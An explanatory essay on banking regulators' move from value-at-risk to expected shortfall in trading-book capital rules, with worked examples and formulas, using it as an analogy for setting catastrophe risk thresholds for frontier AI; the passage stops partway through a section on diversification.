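# Banking regulation's move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall as a precedent for AI risk limits

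## Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and bank capital rules

Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) each summarize the possible losses on a portfolio of investments in a single number. VaR is the loss that the portfolio has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a stated period. ES, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 2.5%. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body that drafts common rules for banks, made VaR the basis for deciding how much capital a bank needs against trading losses. After the financial crisis of 2007–09 it chose ES instead. Anyone who sets a limit on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems faces a similar choice between capping only the probability of a disaster and also counting its size.

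### Capital and the trading book

A bank funds its assets partly with money it owes, such as deposits and bonds, and partly with capital, which it does not have to pay back. Capital comes chiefly from what shareholders put in and the profits the bank has kept. It is the amount by which assets exceed debts, not a store of cash, and a capital requirement sets a legal minimum for this amount. For example, a bank with assets of 100 and debts of 92 has capital of 8. If its assets lose 5, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing, but if they lose 10, the bank can no longer repay everyone.

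Regulators scale a bank's minimum capital to its risk. They weight each asset by how risky it is and call the total "risk-weighted assets". Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's total capital must be at least 8% of that total, and its highest-quality capital, mostly common shares and retained profits, at least 4.5%. Banks must hold further buffers above these minimums. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out how to include trading losses. The bank calculates a capital charge for market risk directly, then multiplies it by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets. A charge of 30 therefore adds 375 to risk-weighted assets, which raises the 8% minimum by 30.

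Market risk is the risk of losses from movements in market prices. Market risk rules apply mainly to the trading book, which holds positions the bank intends to resell soon, profit from through short-term price moves or use in arbitrage, along with the hedges for those positions. Everything else, such as a mortgage the bank will keep until it is paid off, belongs to the banking book, where capital mainly covers the risk that borrowers default. Johnson (2011) explains the reason for the split in *A Fundamental Review of Capital Charges Associated with Trading Activities*. A loan held to maturity often has no observable price, and a dip in its estimated value may never become a loss, whereas a trader who intends to sell next week is exposed to next week's price. The same bond could go in either book, depending on the bank's stated intention.

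The trading book is a small part of most banks' business, but it can cause large losses. Market risk made up 4.0% of the risk-weighted assets of large international banks at the end of 2017, according to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). Yet the Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) identifies the trading book as an important source of losses in the financial crisis.

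### A committee without legal power

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries established the Basel Committee in 1975. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, and it decides by consensus. Under its *Charter*, it has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members commit to writing its standards into their own law by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so members may go further.

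A Basel standard therefore binds a bank only once the bank's own country enacts it. In the United States, three federal agencies enacted the 1996 standard through a joint rule in the Federal Register (1996), and banks with significant market risk had to comply from January 1998. A country that enacts a standard late or in altered form breaks a commitment to the other members but does not break any law.

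### Internal models and the standardised approach

One of the two main ways a bank can compute its capital requirement for market risk is the standardised approach, a formula whose risk weights and correlations the regulator sets. In the current version, which the Basel Committee likens to a stress test, the bank works out how much its positions would lose if each market variable, such as an interest rate or a share price, moved slightly. It multiplies each result by the prescribed risk weight, which scales the small move up to a stressed one, and combines the results using the prescribed correlations. Because correlations shift in a crisis, the bank does this calculation with high, medium and low correlations and uses the largest result. It then adds separate charges for defaults and exotic instruments. The older version was much cruder, sorting positions into categories and putting a fixed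 charge on each.

An internal model is a bank's own statistical model of its losses, which a supervisor may allow it to use instead of the formula. The rules don't prescribe a particular type of model. One permitted method is historical simulation, in which the bank recalculates the value of today's portfolio under the price changes of each of, say, the last 250 trading days. This yields 250 hypothetical profits and losses. The third-largest loss is the 99% VaR, because only two of the 250 days, or 0.8%, were worse.

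The Basel Committee allowed internal models in 1996 because the industry asked for them, and banks had a financial reason to ask. As Johnson notes, a model usually produces a lower charge than the formula because it gives fuller credit for hedges. The current rules limit this saving with an output floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. In the Committee's illustration, a bank's chosen methods produce risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standardised approaches produce 140, so the bank must use 101.5 (72.5% of 140).

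### The two measures

Let *L* be the loss on a portfolio over some fixed period, with losses counted as positive numbers. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, define VaR at confidence level α as a quantile of the loss distribution:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \inf\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}$$

In words, it is the smallest number ℓ such that the loss stays at or below ℓ with probability at least α. Their definition of ES averages these quantiles over the whole tail, from α up to 100%:

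$$\mathrm{ES}_{\alpha}(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1} \mathrm{VaR}_{u}(L)\,du$$

An example with 1,000 equally likely days makes the difference concrete.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with no loss | 975 | 975 |
| Days with a loss of 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Days with a loss of 200 | 0 | 5 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 10 |
| 97.5% ES | 10 | 48 |

The 99% VaR is the smallest loss that is not exceeded on at least 990 of the 1,000 days. It is 10 for both portfolios, because only 975 days have no loss, while the loss is at most 10 on all 1,000 days in portfolio A and on 995 days in portfolio B. The 97.5% ES is the average loss over the worst 25 days. In A, the loss is 10 on each of those days, so the ES is 10. In B, the loss is 10 on 20 of them and 200 on the other five, which makes a total of 1,200 and an ES of 48. If the loss on those five days had been 2,000 instead of 200,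 B's ES would have been 408 and its 99% VaR still 10.

The example also shows why the formula for ES is an integral. People often describe ES as the average loss when losses are at least as large as the VaR, which is correct for a smooth distribution. In this example, however, the 97.5% VaR is zero for both portfolios because exactly 975 of the 1,000 days have no loss. Every day has a loss of at least zero, so using that description would mean averaging all 1,000 days, which gives 1.2 for portfolio B. The integral averages the losses over exactly the worst 2.5% of the probability, which gives 48.

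The table uses the confidence levels from the rules, 99% for VaR and 97.5% for ES. The Basel Committee describes a 97.5% ES as roughly equivalent to a 99% VaR. The two are equal in portfolio A but differ when the tail is fat, as in portfolio B.

A drawback of ES is that it depends on the outcomes about which a bank has the least data. Suppose a bank holds portfolio B and has 250 days of history, each an independent draw from the 1,000. The chance that this history contains none of the days with a loss of 200 is 0.995 to the power of 250, or about 29%. In that case, the bank could not distinguish B from A using its history, whichever measure it used.

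### The rules of 1996 and 2009

The January 1996 amendment required a bank with an internal model to compute VaR every day at 99% confidence, using a price shock equivalent to ten trading days and at least one year of data. The capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the preceding sixty business days. The tripled average ordinarily set the charge, unless the previous day's VaR was more than three times the recent average.

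Banks disliked the multiplier, and some told the Basel Committee that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee kept it as a minimum and listed what it thought the models missed. Large price moves happen more often than a normal distribution implies, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. VaR estimates generally used end-of-day positions and left out trading within the day, many models valued complex instruments by simplified methods, and none could adequately capture exceptional events. The Committee therefore knew when it brought VaR into the rules that the measure left out much of what happens in the extremes, and it covered the gap with a flat factor of three. That factor does not distinguish between portfolios A and B. If the losses in the example were ten-day losses and VaR held steady at 10, each portfolio would need capital of 30, which is three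 times the worst loss in A and less than a sixth of the worst loss in B.

The one-year minimum for data was another compromise. The Committee recognised in 1996 that a short window could produce a very low figure if it covered an unusually calm period, as happened before the crisis. Johnson gives the example of top-rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. From 2004 to the end of 2007, the extra yield investors demanded on them over US government bonds averaged 85 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with a standard deviation of 25. A VaR model based on those years would have shown almost no risk, but in 2008 the extra yield went above 1,400 basis points, a move of 53 standard deviations.

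In July 2009 the Committee responded with a package that people came to call Basel 2.5. Its main addition to the VaR rule was stressed VaR, which applies the same 99%, ten-day calculation to the bank's current portfolio but takes the market data from a continuous twelve-month period of significant financial stress, such as 2007–08. This is an instance of stressed calibration, the practice of estimating a risk measure from a bad period in the past instead of from recent data. The Basel Committee required capital equal to the sum of the two parts:

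$$c = \max\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\; m_c \cdot \mathrm{VaR}_{avg}\} + \max\{\mathrm{sVaR}_{t-1},\; m_s \cdot \mathrm{sVaR}_{avg}\}$$

Here sVaR is stressed VaR, the subscript *t*−1 denotes the latest available figure, *avg* denotes the sixty-day average, and each multiplier *m* is at least 3. Basel 2.5 also added separate charges for defaults and credit downgrades. Johnson reports that the whole package was expected to raise market risk capital at large international banks to three or four times its earlier level.

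That is a lot more capital, but stressed VaR is still a quantile. If portfolios A and B also both had a stressed VaR of 10, each would need 60 in capital, and the rule would still treat them alike. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) settled on a 97.5% ES, which reflects both the size and the likelihood of losses in the tail. The January 2016 standard replaced both VaR figures with a single ES calibrated to a period of stress.

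### Catastrophe tolerances for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A catastrophe tolerance is the level of catastrophic risk from such a model that a developer or regulator declares acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold and defines it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a company might declare that its model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the probability of a cyberattack that costs over a set amount.

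Older industries have had risk limits for decades. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers have so far tended to set thresholds for what a model can do instead, as a proxy for risk.

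A tolerance that takes the form of a maximum probability of harm above some severity is a probability limit: it caps the chance of crossing the line and takes no account of how far beyond the line the harm goes. That is a VaR limit in other words. If *L* is the harm in a year, *s* the severity and *p* the highest acceptable probability, then

$$P(L > s) \le p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{VaR}_{1-p}(L) \le s$$

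The equivalence follows from the definition of VaR. The left side holds exactly when the harm stays at or below *s* with probability at least 1 − *p*, and VaR is the smallest value of *s* for which this is true. The same distributions therefore meet a VaR limit, which caps the severity at a fixed probability, and the corresponding limit on the probability of exceeding a fixed severity.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that an AI system kills more than 1,000 people. One system has exactly that chance of killing 2,000 people, another has the same chance of killing 200 million, and neither does any other harm. Both are within the tolerance, but expected shortfall at the 99.99% level is 2,000 deaths for the first system and 200 million for the second.

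A regulator can also limit the expected harm, or draw a curve that sets a maximum frequency for each number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues find that regulation of fatal risks uses such curves, or other sets of several paired values, much more often than a single pair. Such a curve amounts to a series of VaR limits at different levels, and the deadlier system would breach it if the curve extended to high enough death tolls. There is also no mathematical obstacle to using ES directly. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives formulas for both measures with losses from AI in mind, but it is hard to know what distribution to put into them. Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions alone.

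### Buffers and permissions

Bank capital rules also differ from catastrophe tolerances in that they use the measured risk to set the size of a buffer. Emmer and colleagues treat a risk measure as an amount of capital, and cite an earlier definition by Artzner and others in which the risk of an unacceptable position is the minimum extra capital that would make it acceptable. A bank that prefers portfolio B to portfolio A may hold it if it finds the capital, so the risk measure works something like a price.

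A catastrophe tolerance is usually a condition that a developer must meet before a large training run or a release. If the developer's risk estimate exceeds the limit, it must either add safety measures and estimate again or not go ahead. Setting money aside cannot make a high probability of mass death acceptable, because money does not absorb that kind of loss.

The two kinds of rule overlap somewhat. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* requires national authorities to ensure that a bank takes immediate measures if it falls short of its capital requirement, so the requirement also acts as a hard limit. Firms also use VaR to set internal risk limits. But the same error has different effects under the two kinds of rule. If a bank understates its risk by a tenth, its buffer is about a tenth too thin, and a multiplier may well cover the difference. If a developer seeking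 permission makes the same error, the decision changes only when the true risk is just above the limit, in which case the developer is approved instead of refused.

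## Why the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk

Even with the multiplier of three, banks held too little capital against their trading books to absorb the losses of the 2007–09 crisis, as the Basel Committee acknowledged in its consultation paper of October 2013. The Committee had raised the requirement in July 2009 through Basel 2.5, but it knew that this did not fix deeper faults. At the same time, it began a "fundamental review of the trading book", starting with an assessment of what had gone wrong.

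The review lasted almost a decade. In January 2011 a working group of staff from central banks and supervisors published a survey of the academic research. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), published that May, proposed, among other changes, moving from VaR to ES because ES captures tail risk better. The Committee issued draft rules in October 2013, a third paper on outstanding issues in December 2014, and the new standard in January 2016. It then found problems with the text while monitoring how banks were implementing it. Its governing body postponed the start from 2019 to 2022, and the Committee published a corrected version in January 2019. The Committee kept ES throughout, and the corrected standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), still relies on it for internal models.

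### Where the losses came from

Credit products, whose value depends on whether borrowers pay, were a key source of the losses. According to the Basel Committee's 2019 explanatory note, the market for traded credit grew rapidly in the early 2000s, and banks built up large trading-book positions with too little capital behind them. The capital was too low partly because the VaR rule used a ten-day horizon. Few issuers default or lose their credit rating in any given ten days, so a ten-day calculation captures little of the risk that they will do so while the bank still holds their bonds.

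The rule also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within those ten days without moving the price. That may be true of one bank in an ordinary week, but in the crisis many banks held similar positions, markets became illiquid, and banks had to keep the positions for much longer than expected while prices fell. Prices fell partly because of a rise in the liquidity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding something that is hard to sell. In a joint response to the first consultation, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and three other trade bodies (2012) attributed the losses on credit products mainly to a dramatic rise in this premium. They wrote that many products fell in price by more than a stressed estimate of the losses from defaults over the product's whole life.

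Hedges and diversification gave less protection than the models assumed. The rules did not limit how much a bank could reduce its capital requirement by holding, say, shares and currencies whose prices had not moved together in the past. The correlations came from pre-crisis data, and the benefit of diversification disappeared during the crisis. The Committee also found that the models captured basis risk poorly. This is the risk that a position and its hedge stop offsetting each other, as when a bank owns a company's bond and insurance against its default, and the bond loses more than the insurance gains.

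Because VaR models drew on recent data, capital requirements also rose once markets were already in trouble. In the working group's survey, *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, Duellmann, Aramonte, Durand and colleagues (2011) warn that such requirements may lead banks to lend more in booms and less in slumps, which worsens the cycle. They found no convincing remedy in the literature, since regulators also want capital to differ between safer and riskier banks.

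Some positions fell outside the market risk rules because the rules relied on a bank's stated intention to trade, which supervisors found hard to verify. Similar risks carried very different capital requirements in the trading book and the banking book, so a bank could save capital by moving an instrument from one to the other. Supervisors also had little power over banks with poor models. If they withdrew permission for a model, the bank had to use the old standardised approach, which could raise its capital requirement so much that supervisors found it hard to take this step.

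### What a change of measure could fix

In its 2019 note, the Basel Committee attributes four weaknesses to the use of VaR: the incentive to take tail risk, the neglect of illiquidity, the poor treatment of credit and the generous allowance for diversification. The Committee blames VaR too much, because most of these faults were in the estimated probability distribution of losses, which a bank needs before it can calculate any risk measure. Duellmann and colleagues make the same distinction, pointing out that an analysis of risk measures does not examine whether the bank has specified its losses correctly.

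Johnson's example of securities backed by commercial mortgages shows that a bank switching from value-at-risk (VaR) to expected shortfall (ES) in 2007, and changing nothing else, would have been just as unprepared. Under a normal distribution fitted to the calm years, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% ES is 2.34. The extra yield on the securities then moved by 53 standard deviations. A ten-day ES, like a ten-day VaR, also assumes that the bank can exit its positions within ten days, and using correlations from a good year lowers both measures. Neither measure covers instruments in the banking book.

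Basel 2.5 addressed some of these problems while keeping VaR. Stressed VaR addressed the reliance on data from calm periods, and the separate charge for defaults and downgrades used different horizons for positions that took longer to sell. But that charge created a new problem, because it produced very different risk-weighted assets from one bank to another.

VaR, stressed or not, ignores the size of the losses beyond its quantile, and no recalibration could change that. The Committee thought this gave banks a perverse incentive to hold positions that carry little risk in normal conditions and a great deal in rare ones. For example, a bank might sell insurance against an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening in the next ten days. The premiums raise its profit, and if it holds nothing else, its 99% VaR shows no loss, whether the payout would be 10 or 10,000. Duellmann and colleagues explain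 that the size of extreme losses matters more to a regulator than to the bank, because a deposit insurer or regulator has to step in and bear part of them.

Measuring credit risk can require both ES and a longer horizon. If we ignore price falls short of default, a bond with a 0.5% chance of default over a year has a 99% VaR of zero for that year, so a longer horizon alone would not have exposed the risk. Its 97.5% ES over the year is a fifth of the loss on default. Over ten days, the default probability is about 0.02% and the ES is less than a hundredth of that loss, so ES without a longer horizon would not have helped much either.

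### Coherence and the 2011 survey

Academics had a more formal complaint about VaR. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four rules for a sensible risk measure and called a measure coherent if it satisfies them all. VaR satisfies three of them: doubling every loss doubles the risk, adding a fixed loss raises the risk by that amount, and a portfolio that always loses more than another is at least as risky. It can break the fourth, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two portfolios together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. This rule reflects the idea that diversification should not make a bank riskier.

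If two loans default independently, each with a probability of 0.7% and a loss of 100, each has a 99% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is 1.4%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of 100. The 97.5% ES is 28 for each loan and 56 for the pair, the sum of the two.

A bank that owns both loans could therefore reduce its VaR from 100 to zero by putting each loan in a separate subsidiary, without changing the loans. The flaw also undermines limits inside a bank. A risk manager who wants to keep total risk within 100 might give one desk a limit of 60 and another a limit of 40. If both desks stay within their limits, a subadditive measure guarantees that the bank's total stays within 100, but under VaR the total can exceed it.

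It is less clear how often VaR fails to be subadditive for real portfolios. VaR is subadditive when market prices follow a joint normal distribution or another of the same elliptical family. Duellmann and colleagues also cite a proof by Danielsson and others that VaR is subadditive at a high enough confidence level if the average loss is finite, though that level may be too high to use. On the other side, they cite work by Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger in which the 99% VaR is not subadditive even when tails are only moderately fat, and an estimate that returns on British share indices have much fatter tails than that. Duellmann and colleagues conclude that market risk generally does not meet the conditions that guarantee subadditivity. But a portfolio can fail those conditions and still have a subadditive VaR, and they describe some of the known counterexamples as artificial or exotic.

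Besides subadditivity and sensitivity to the size of extreme losses, Duellmann and colleagues credit ES with depending less on the confidence level, which is seldom chosen for an objective reason. For one of the loans above, raising the level from 99% to 99.5% increases VaR from zero to 100, but ES only from 70 to 100.

The survey also records objections to ES, which is harder to compute and backtest than VaR. Yamai and Yoshiba found that with fat-tailed losses, estimates of ES were much more volatile than estimates of VaR. Other research found that investors who hedge to minimize either measure can end up with extremely risky positions. On balance, the group thought that computing had advanced enough to make ES practical and that many of the objections had turned out less severe than first expected. It also saw promise in spectral risk measures, which generalize ES and can weight losses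 to reflect an investor's aversion to risk.

The survey gave its authors' views and made no recommendation on the Committee's behalf, so it is hard to tell how much coherence influenced the decision. The Committee itself cited tail risk as its reason in 2012, 2013 and 2016.

### What else changed

The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall and changed nearly every other part of the calculation at the same time.

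| Fault in the old rules | Would ES alone cure it? | Change in the 2016 standard |
|---|---|---|
| The size of losses beyond the 99% quantile had no effect | Yes, if the model has the tail right | ES instead of VaR |
| Models used data from calm markets | No | Calibration to a period of stress |
| Banks could supposedly exit every position in ten days | No | Horizons that vary with liquidity |
| Models captured credit risk poorly | In part | A separate default charge, and no internal models for securitisations |
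| Models left out basis risk and other risk factors | No | Tests of each desk's model, and an add-on for risk factors with too few observed prices |
| Diversification saved too much capital | No | A limit on the saving |
| Banks could choose the cheaper book | No | Lists of what belongs in each book, and strict limits on switching |
| Supervisors had no credible alternative to a poor model | No | A new standardised approach, which also serves as a floor |

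Model approval became much more detailed. Supervisors assess a bank's modelling as a whole, and the bank then nominates the trading desks where it wants to use a model. Each desk must pass backtesting and a profit-and-loss attribution test, which checks whether its model contains the risk factors that drive its actual results. A desk that fails has to use the standardised approach. Even on a desk that passes, only risk factors with enough real, verifiable prices go into the ES calculation, and the bank must hold separate capital for the others, based on a stress scenario.

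Because the rules limit the benefit of diversification, the ES charge is the average of the ES of the whole portfolio and the sum of the ES figures for each class of risk, such as interest rates or share prices. If the portfolio's ES is 18 and the separate figures add up to 30, the charge is 24, a third more than the portfolio's ES.

Nobody can therefore credit later results to ES alone. Even where tails are fat enough for the change of measure to matter, other parts of the package can easily matter more. The longest liquidity horizon in the 2013 proposals was a year, or about 250 trading days. Banks commonly scale risk by the square root of time, so moving from ten days to 250 would multiply the measured risk by five. Duellmann and colleagues report that many studies find this rule inaccurate, so five is only a rough estimate. If a bank has more capital after the reform, or fares better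 in the next crisis, the longer horizons may explain more of the improvement than the switch to ES.

Comparisons with Basel 2.5 have a further complication, because the reform removed one source of capital, the unstressed VaR charge, while adding several others.

### The industry's response

The banks' associations, including ISDA, supported the move from VaR to ES, which they described as coherent and subadditive. They also expected ES to be more stable than VaR, because it is an average and VaR is a single point on the distribution. This expectation is hard to reconcile with Yamai and Yoshiba's finding, since an average over a few extreme losses can be very unstable. The associations acknowledged this problem when they discussed the confidence level.

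They wanted to average the worst 5% of cases, though the Committee chose the worst 2.5% (a 97.5% ES). In 250 days of data, the worst 5% gives twelve or thirteen observations, against about six for the worst 2.5%, so the estimate would vary less. They also calculated that a 95% ES would require about as much capital as a 99% VaR if tails were of medium fatness. They feared that with a higher threshold, a few extreme days would decide how much capital each business line needed, and a line with some but not excessive tail risk might need none.

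The associations assumed that ES would allow the minimum multiplier to fall to one. They also argued that, with their proposals for better backtesting, modelled capital would not need a floor based on the standardised approach. They said that banks had cut their leverage and greatly improved their models since the crisis, and that regulators should encourage them to continue. The Basel Committee took nearly the opposite view in 2013, writing that the framework had become too reliant on internal models that reflect "a private view of risk". It was still considering a floor at that point, and included one in the 2016 standard. A lower multiplier and no floor would both have reduced capital, so the associations had an obvious interest here, but their point about sample size is still sound.

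The two sides were closer on model approval. The associations agreed that supervisors should approve models desk by desk, but they wanted a gradual transition for a desk whose model performed badly, so that its capital requirement would not jump when it lost approval. In the 2016 design, a desk either passes or moves to the standardised approach. The Committee instead brought the two approaches closer together, which makes the jump smaller but still sudden. The associations also suggested simpler standardised rules for less sophisticated banks, and the Committee proposed a simplified alternative in 2018.

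The firms' representatives objected more strongly to calibrating ES to a period of stress. They thought this would count the same risk twice, since banks already held other buffers against stress. They argued that stress calibration might suit a portfolio that bets on the direction of markets, but not a diversified one whose main risk is basis risk. They also warned that firms could easily arbitrage an ES based on a short stress period with few scenarios. Instead, they proposed using ordinary ES for the minimum requirement and having supervisors cover the difference between ordinary and stressed ES through the extra capital they set for individual banks.

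The Basel Committee kept the stressed calibration because banks need capital most when markets are under stress, and because it wanted requirements to swing less with the cycle. It acknowledged that different asset classes do not usually come under stress at the same time, and asked for stress periods relevant to each bank's own portfolio. Industry associations had criticized Basel 2.5 as a patchwork in which VaR, stressed VaR and two further charges partly covered the same risks. Using a single stressed measure removed some of that overlap.

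The disagreement over liquidity was more about method than aim. The associations warned that a strict test of how easily an instrument trades would keep new products out of the trading book, where they might have become liquid. They thought such a test would have prevented some important markets from developing, and asked the Committee to consider whether a bank can hedge the underlying risk factors. In 2013 the Committee assigned liquidity horizons to broad categories of risk factors. It also replaced a proposed capital add-on for sudden jumps in liquidity premiums with a separate assessment of desks that trade especially illiquid or complex products.

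The industry had its clearest success on the boundary between the trading book and the banking book. In 2012 the Committee proposed two ways to draw it, one based on evidence of trading and the other on how a bank values its assets. The valuation option would have moved into the trading book many bonds that banks hold as a liquidity reserve and report at market value. The industry associations pointed out that it would count the interest rate risk of those bonds but ignore the debts that fund them. A bank whose bonds and debts matched exactly would have no interest rate risk but still face a large new capital requirement. Accounting standards also differ between countries, so the same holding could end up in the trading book in one country and the banking book in another.

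The Basel Committee kept the link to trading but responded to the comments by adding lists of instruments that belong in one book or the other. It conceded much less on moving assets between the books. The associations wanted banks to be able to move assets into the banking book when a market dried up and prices fell far below what the assets were likely to pay in the end. The 2016 standard allows switches between the books only in rare cases, and if a switch lowers a bank's capital requirement, the bank must hold the difference as a fixed extra capital charge.

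## How the new limit was calibrated

At any given confidence level, ES is at least as high as VaR, so switching from VaR to ES at 99% would have raised almost every bank's capital requirement. Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, put the increase at about 15% for normally distributed losses and 54% for a distribution with very fat tails. The Basel Committee avoided this by lowering the level to 97.5%, which it said in its October 2013 consultation would provide "a broadly similar level of risk capture" to the 99% VaR. The Committee also expected the results to be more stable and often less sensitive to extreme observations, but that claim is harder to defend.

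### Why 97.5%

For a normal distribution, the two measures almost coincide. Take losses with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let φ be the density. The 97.5% quantile is 1.96. The derivative of φ(*x*) is −*x*φ(*x*), so the integral of *x*φ(*x*) from 1.96 upwards is simply φ(1.96). Dividing by the probability of the tail gives the average loss within it:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{97.5\%} = \frac{1}{0.025}\int_{1.96}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \frac{\varphi(1.96)}{0.025} = \frac{0.0584}{0.025} \approx 2.34$$

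The 99% VaR is the 99% quantile, 2.33. Changing the measure therefore raises the result by about half a percent, whatever the standard deviation.

Market losses have fatter tails than this. A common stand-in is the Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but gives extreme values more probability, especially when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is low. With three degrees of freedom, its density is 6√3 / (π(3 + *x*²)²) and its 97.5% quantile is 3.182. The same calculation gives

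$$\mathrm{ES}_{97.5\%} = \frac{1}{0.025}\cdot\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{\pi\,(3+3.182^2)} \approx 5.04$$

The 99% VaR is 4.54, so ES is 11% higher. (These figures are in units of the distribution's scale; its standard deviation is √3.)

Danielsson and Zhou also derive a formula for fat tails in general. If the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*⁻ᵃ for large *x*, then *a* is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. Far enough into the tail,

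$$\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{97.5\%}}{\mathrm{VaR}_{99\%}} \approx \frac{a}{a-1}\cdot 2.5^{-1/a}$$

This ratio is 1.04 for an index of 5, 1.11 for an index of 3 and 1.26 for an index of 2. They consider this range more than wide enough for the tails commonly observed in markets.

The banks' associations had asked for a 95% ES, which they thought would match the 99% VaR for tails of medium fatness. But it would be lower than the 99% VaR for both distributions above, by 11% for the normal (at 2.06) and 15% for the Student t (at 3.87). The general formula, with 5 in place of 2.5, shows that the two measures are equal only when the tail index is about 1.5, and a tail that fat has infinite variance.

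Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the two measures are equally informative in most cases, since multiplying the VaR by a small constant gives the ES. That holds if the tail is smooth, but not for a portfolio like B in the earlier example, whose 97.5% ES was 48 and whose 99% VaR was 10. The change of measure made little difference to the requirement for an ordinary mix of shares and bonds. It mattered mainly for banks that sold insurance against rare events or held similar positions.

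### The stressed period

The capital calculation adds several steps to the basic ES, set out in *Internal models approach*, chapter MAR33 of the Basel Committee's current standard. A bank computes ES every day, using the twelve months that would have been worst for its present portfolio. It must search for that period in data going back at least to 2007, and repeat the search at least every quarter.

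The difficulty is that a bank's model may contain thousands of market variables, or risk factors, and many have no price history that long. Some did not exist. When a new benchmark interest rate has replaced an old one, for example, the Basel Committee lets a bank use the old rate for the stressed period. In general, the bank picks a reduced set of risk factors with long histories, computes the stressed ES on those alone, and scales it up:

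$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{R,S} \times \max\left(\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}},\,1\right)$$

The subscripts *R* and *F* stand for the reduced and full sets of factors, and *S* and *C* for the stressed period and the current twelve months. The ratio measures how much risk the reduced set leaves out today. The reduced set's ES must be at least 75% of the full set's, on average over twelve weeks, so the ratio should average no more than about 4/3. It cannot go below one, so it never lowers a bank's requirement, even when the omitted factors include hedges.

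The ratio assumes that the omitted factors account for the same share of risk in a crisis as they do now, which recent data cannot confirm. If they add a fifth to the ES this year but would have doubled it in 2008, the formula adds only a fifth. Factors with short histories often belong to newer or less liquid products, so the formula may well understate risk in a crisis.

### Liquidity horizons

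Each risk factor now has a liquidity horizon instead of the old flat ten days. The horizon is the time a bank would need to sell or hedge its exposure in a stressed market without moving the price. The Committee sets the horizons because a bank estimating its own may not allow for others selling at the same time.

| Horizon | Examples of risk factors | Multiple of ten-day risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Large companies' share prices, interest rates in major currencies | 1.00 |
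| 20 days | Small companies' share prices, energy prices | 1.41 |
| 40 days | Credit spreads of highly rated companies | 2.00 |
| 60 days | Credit spreads of lower-rated companies | 2.45 |
| 120 days | Volatility of credit spreads | 3.46 |

A credit spread is the extra yield on a bond that compensates investors for default risk and illiquidity. A bank may lengthen a horizon but not shorten it, except that the horizon need not run far beyond the instrument's life.

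The multiples in the table come from the square-root-of-time rule. A real portfolio mixes horizons, and the Basel Committee combines them with this formula:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \sqrt{\mathrm{ES}_T(P)^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{5}\left(\mathrm{ES}_T(P,j)\sqrt{\frac{LH_j - LH_{j-1}}{T}}\right)^2}$$

*T* is ten days, and *LH*₁ to *LH*₅ are the five horizons. ES_T(P) is the ten-day ES when every risk factor can move, and ES_T(P, *j*) is the ten-day ES when only the factors with a horizon of at least *LH*ⱼ can move.

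The formula can be read as a series of stages. For the first ten days, the bank is exposed to all risk factors. On day 10 it sheds its exposure to the most liquid ones, and from day 10 to day 20 it can lose money only on the others. From day 20 to day 40 the exposure is smaller still, and so on to day 120. The square root inside the sum scales a ten-day loss to the length of each stage. The formula then adds the squares of the stage losses, as one would for independent losses. If all factors have a 40-day horizon, the terms under the outer square root add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 times the squared ten-day ES, so the result is twice the ten-day figure, as in the table.

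Danielsson and Zhou note that the square-root rule is exact only for independent normal returns with constant volatility, and that its estimates may otherwise be too high or too low. Prices that keep falling for weeks break the assumption of independence. The Committee at first preferred to measure price changes over the full horizon directly, but there is too little history for that. Even 100 separate one-month changes require more than eight years of data. The final version therefore measures ten-day changes and scales them up. It also dropped the 2013 draft's one-year horizon, which lowered the largest scaling multiple from 5 to about 3.5.

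### Diversification and missing data

A bank may use its own estimates of correlations within each of five classes of risk (interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads). Across classes, the standard gives the bank half of the benefit that its model shows:

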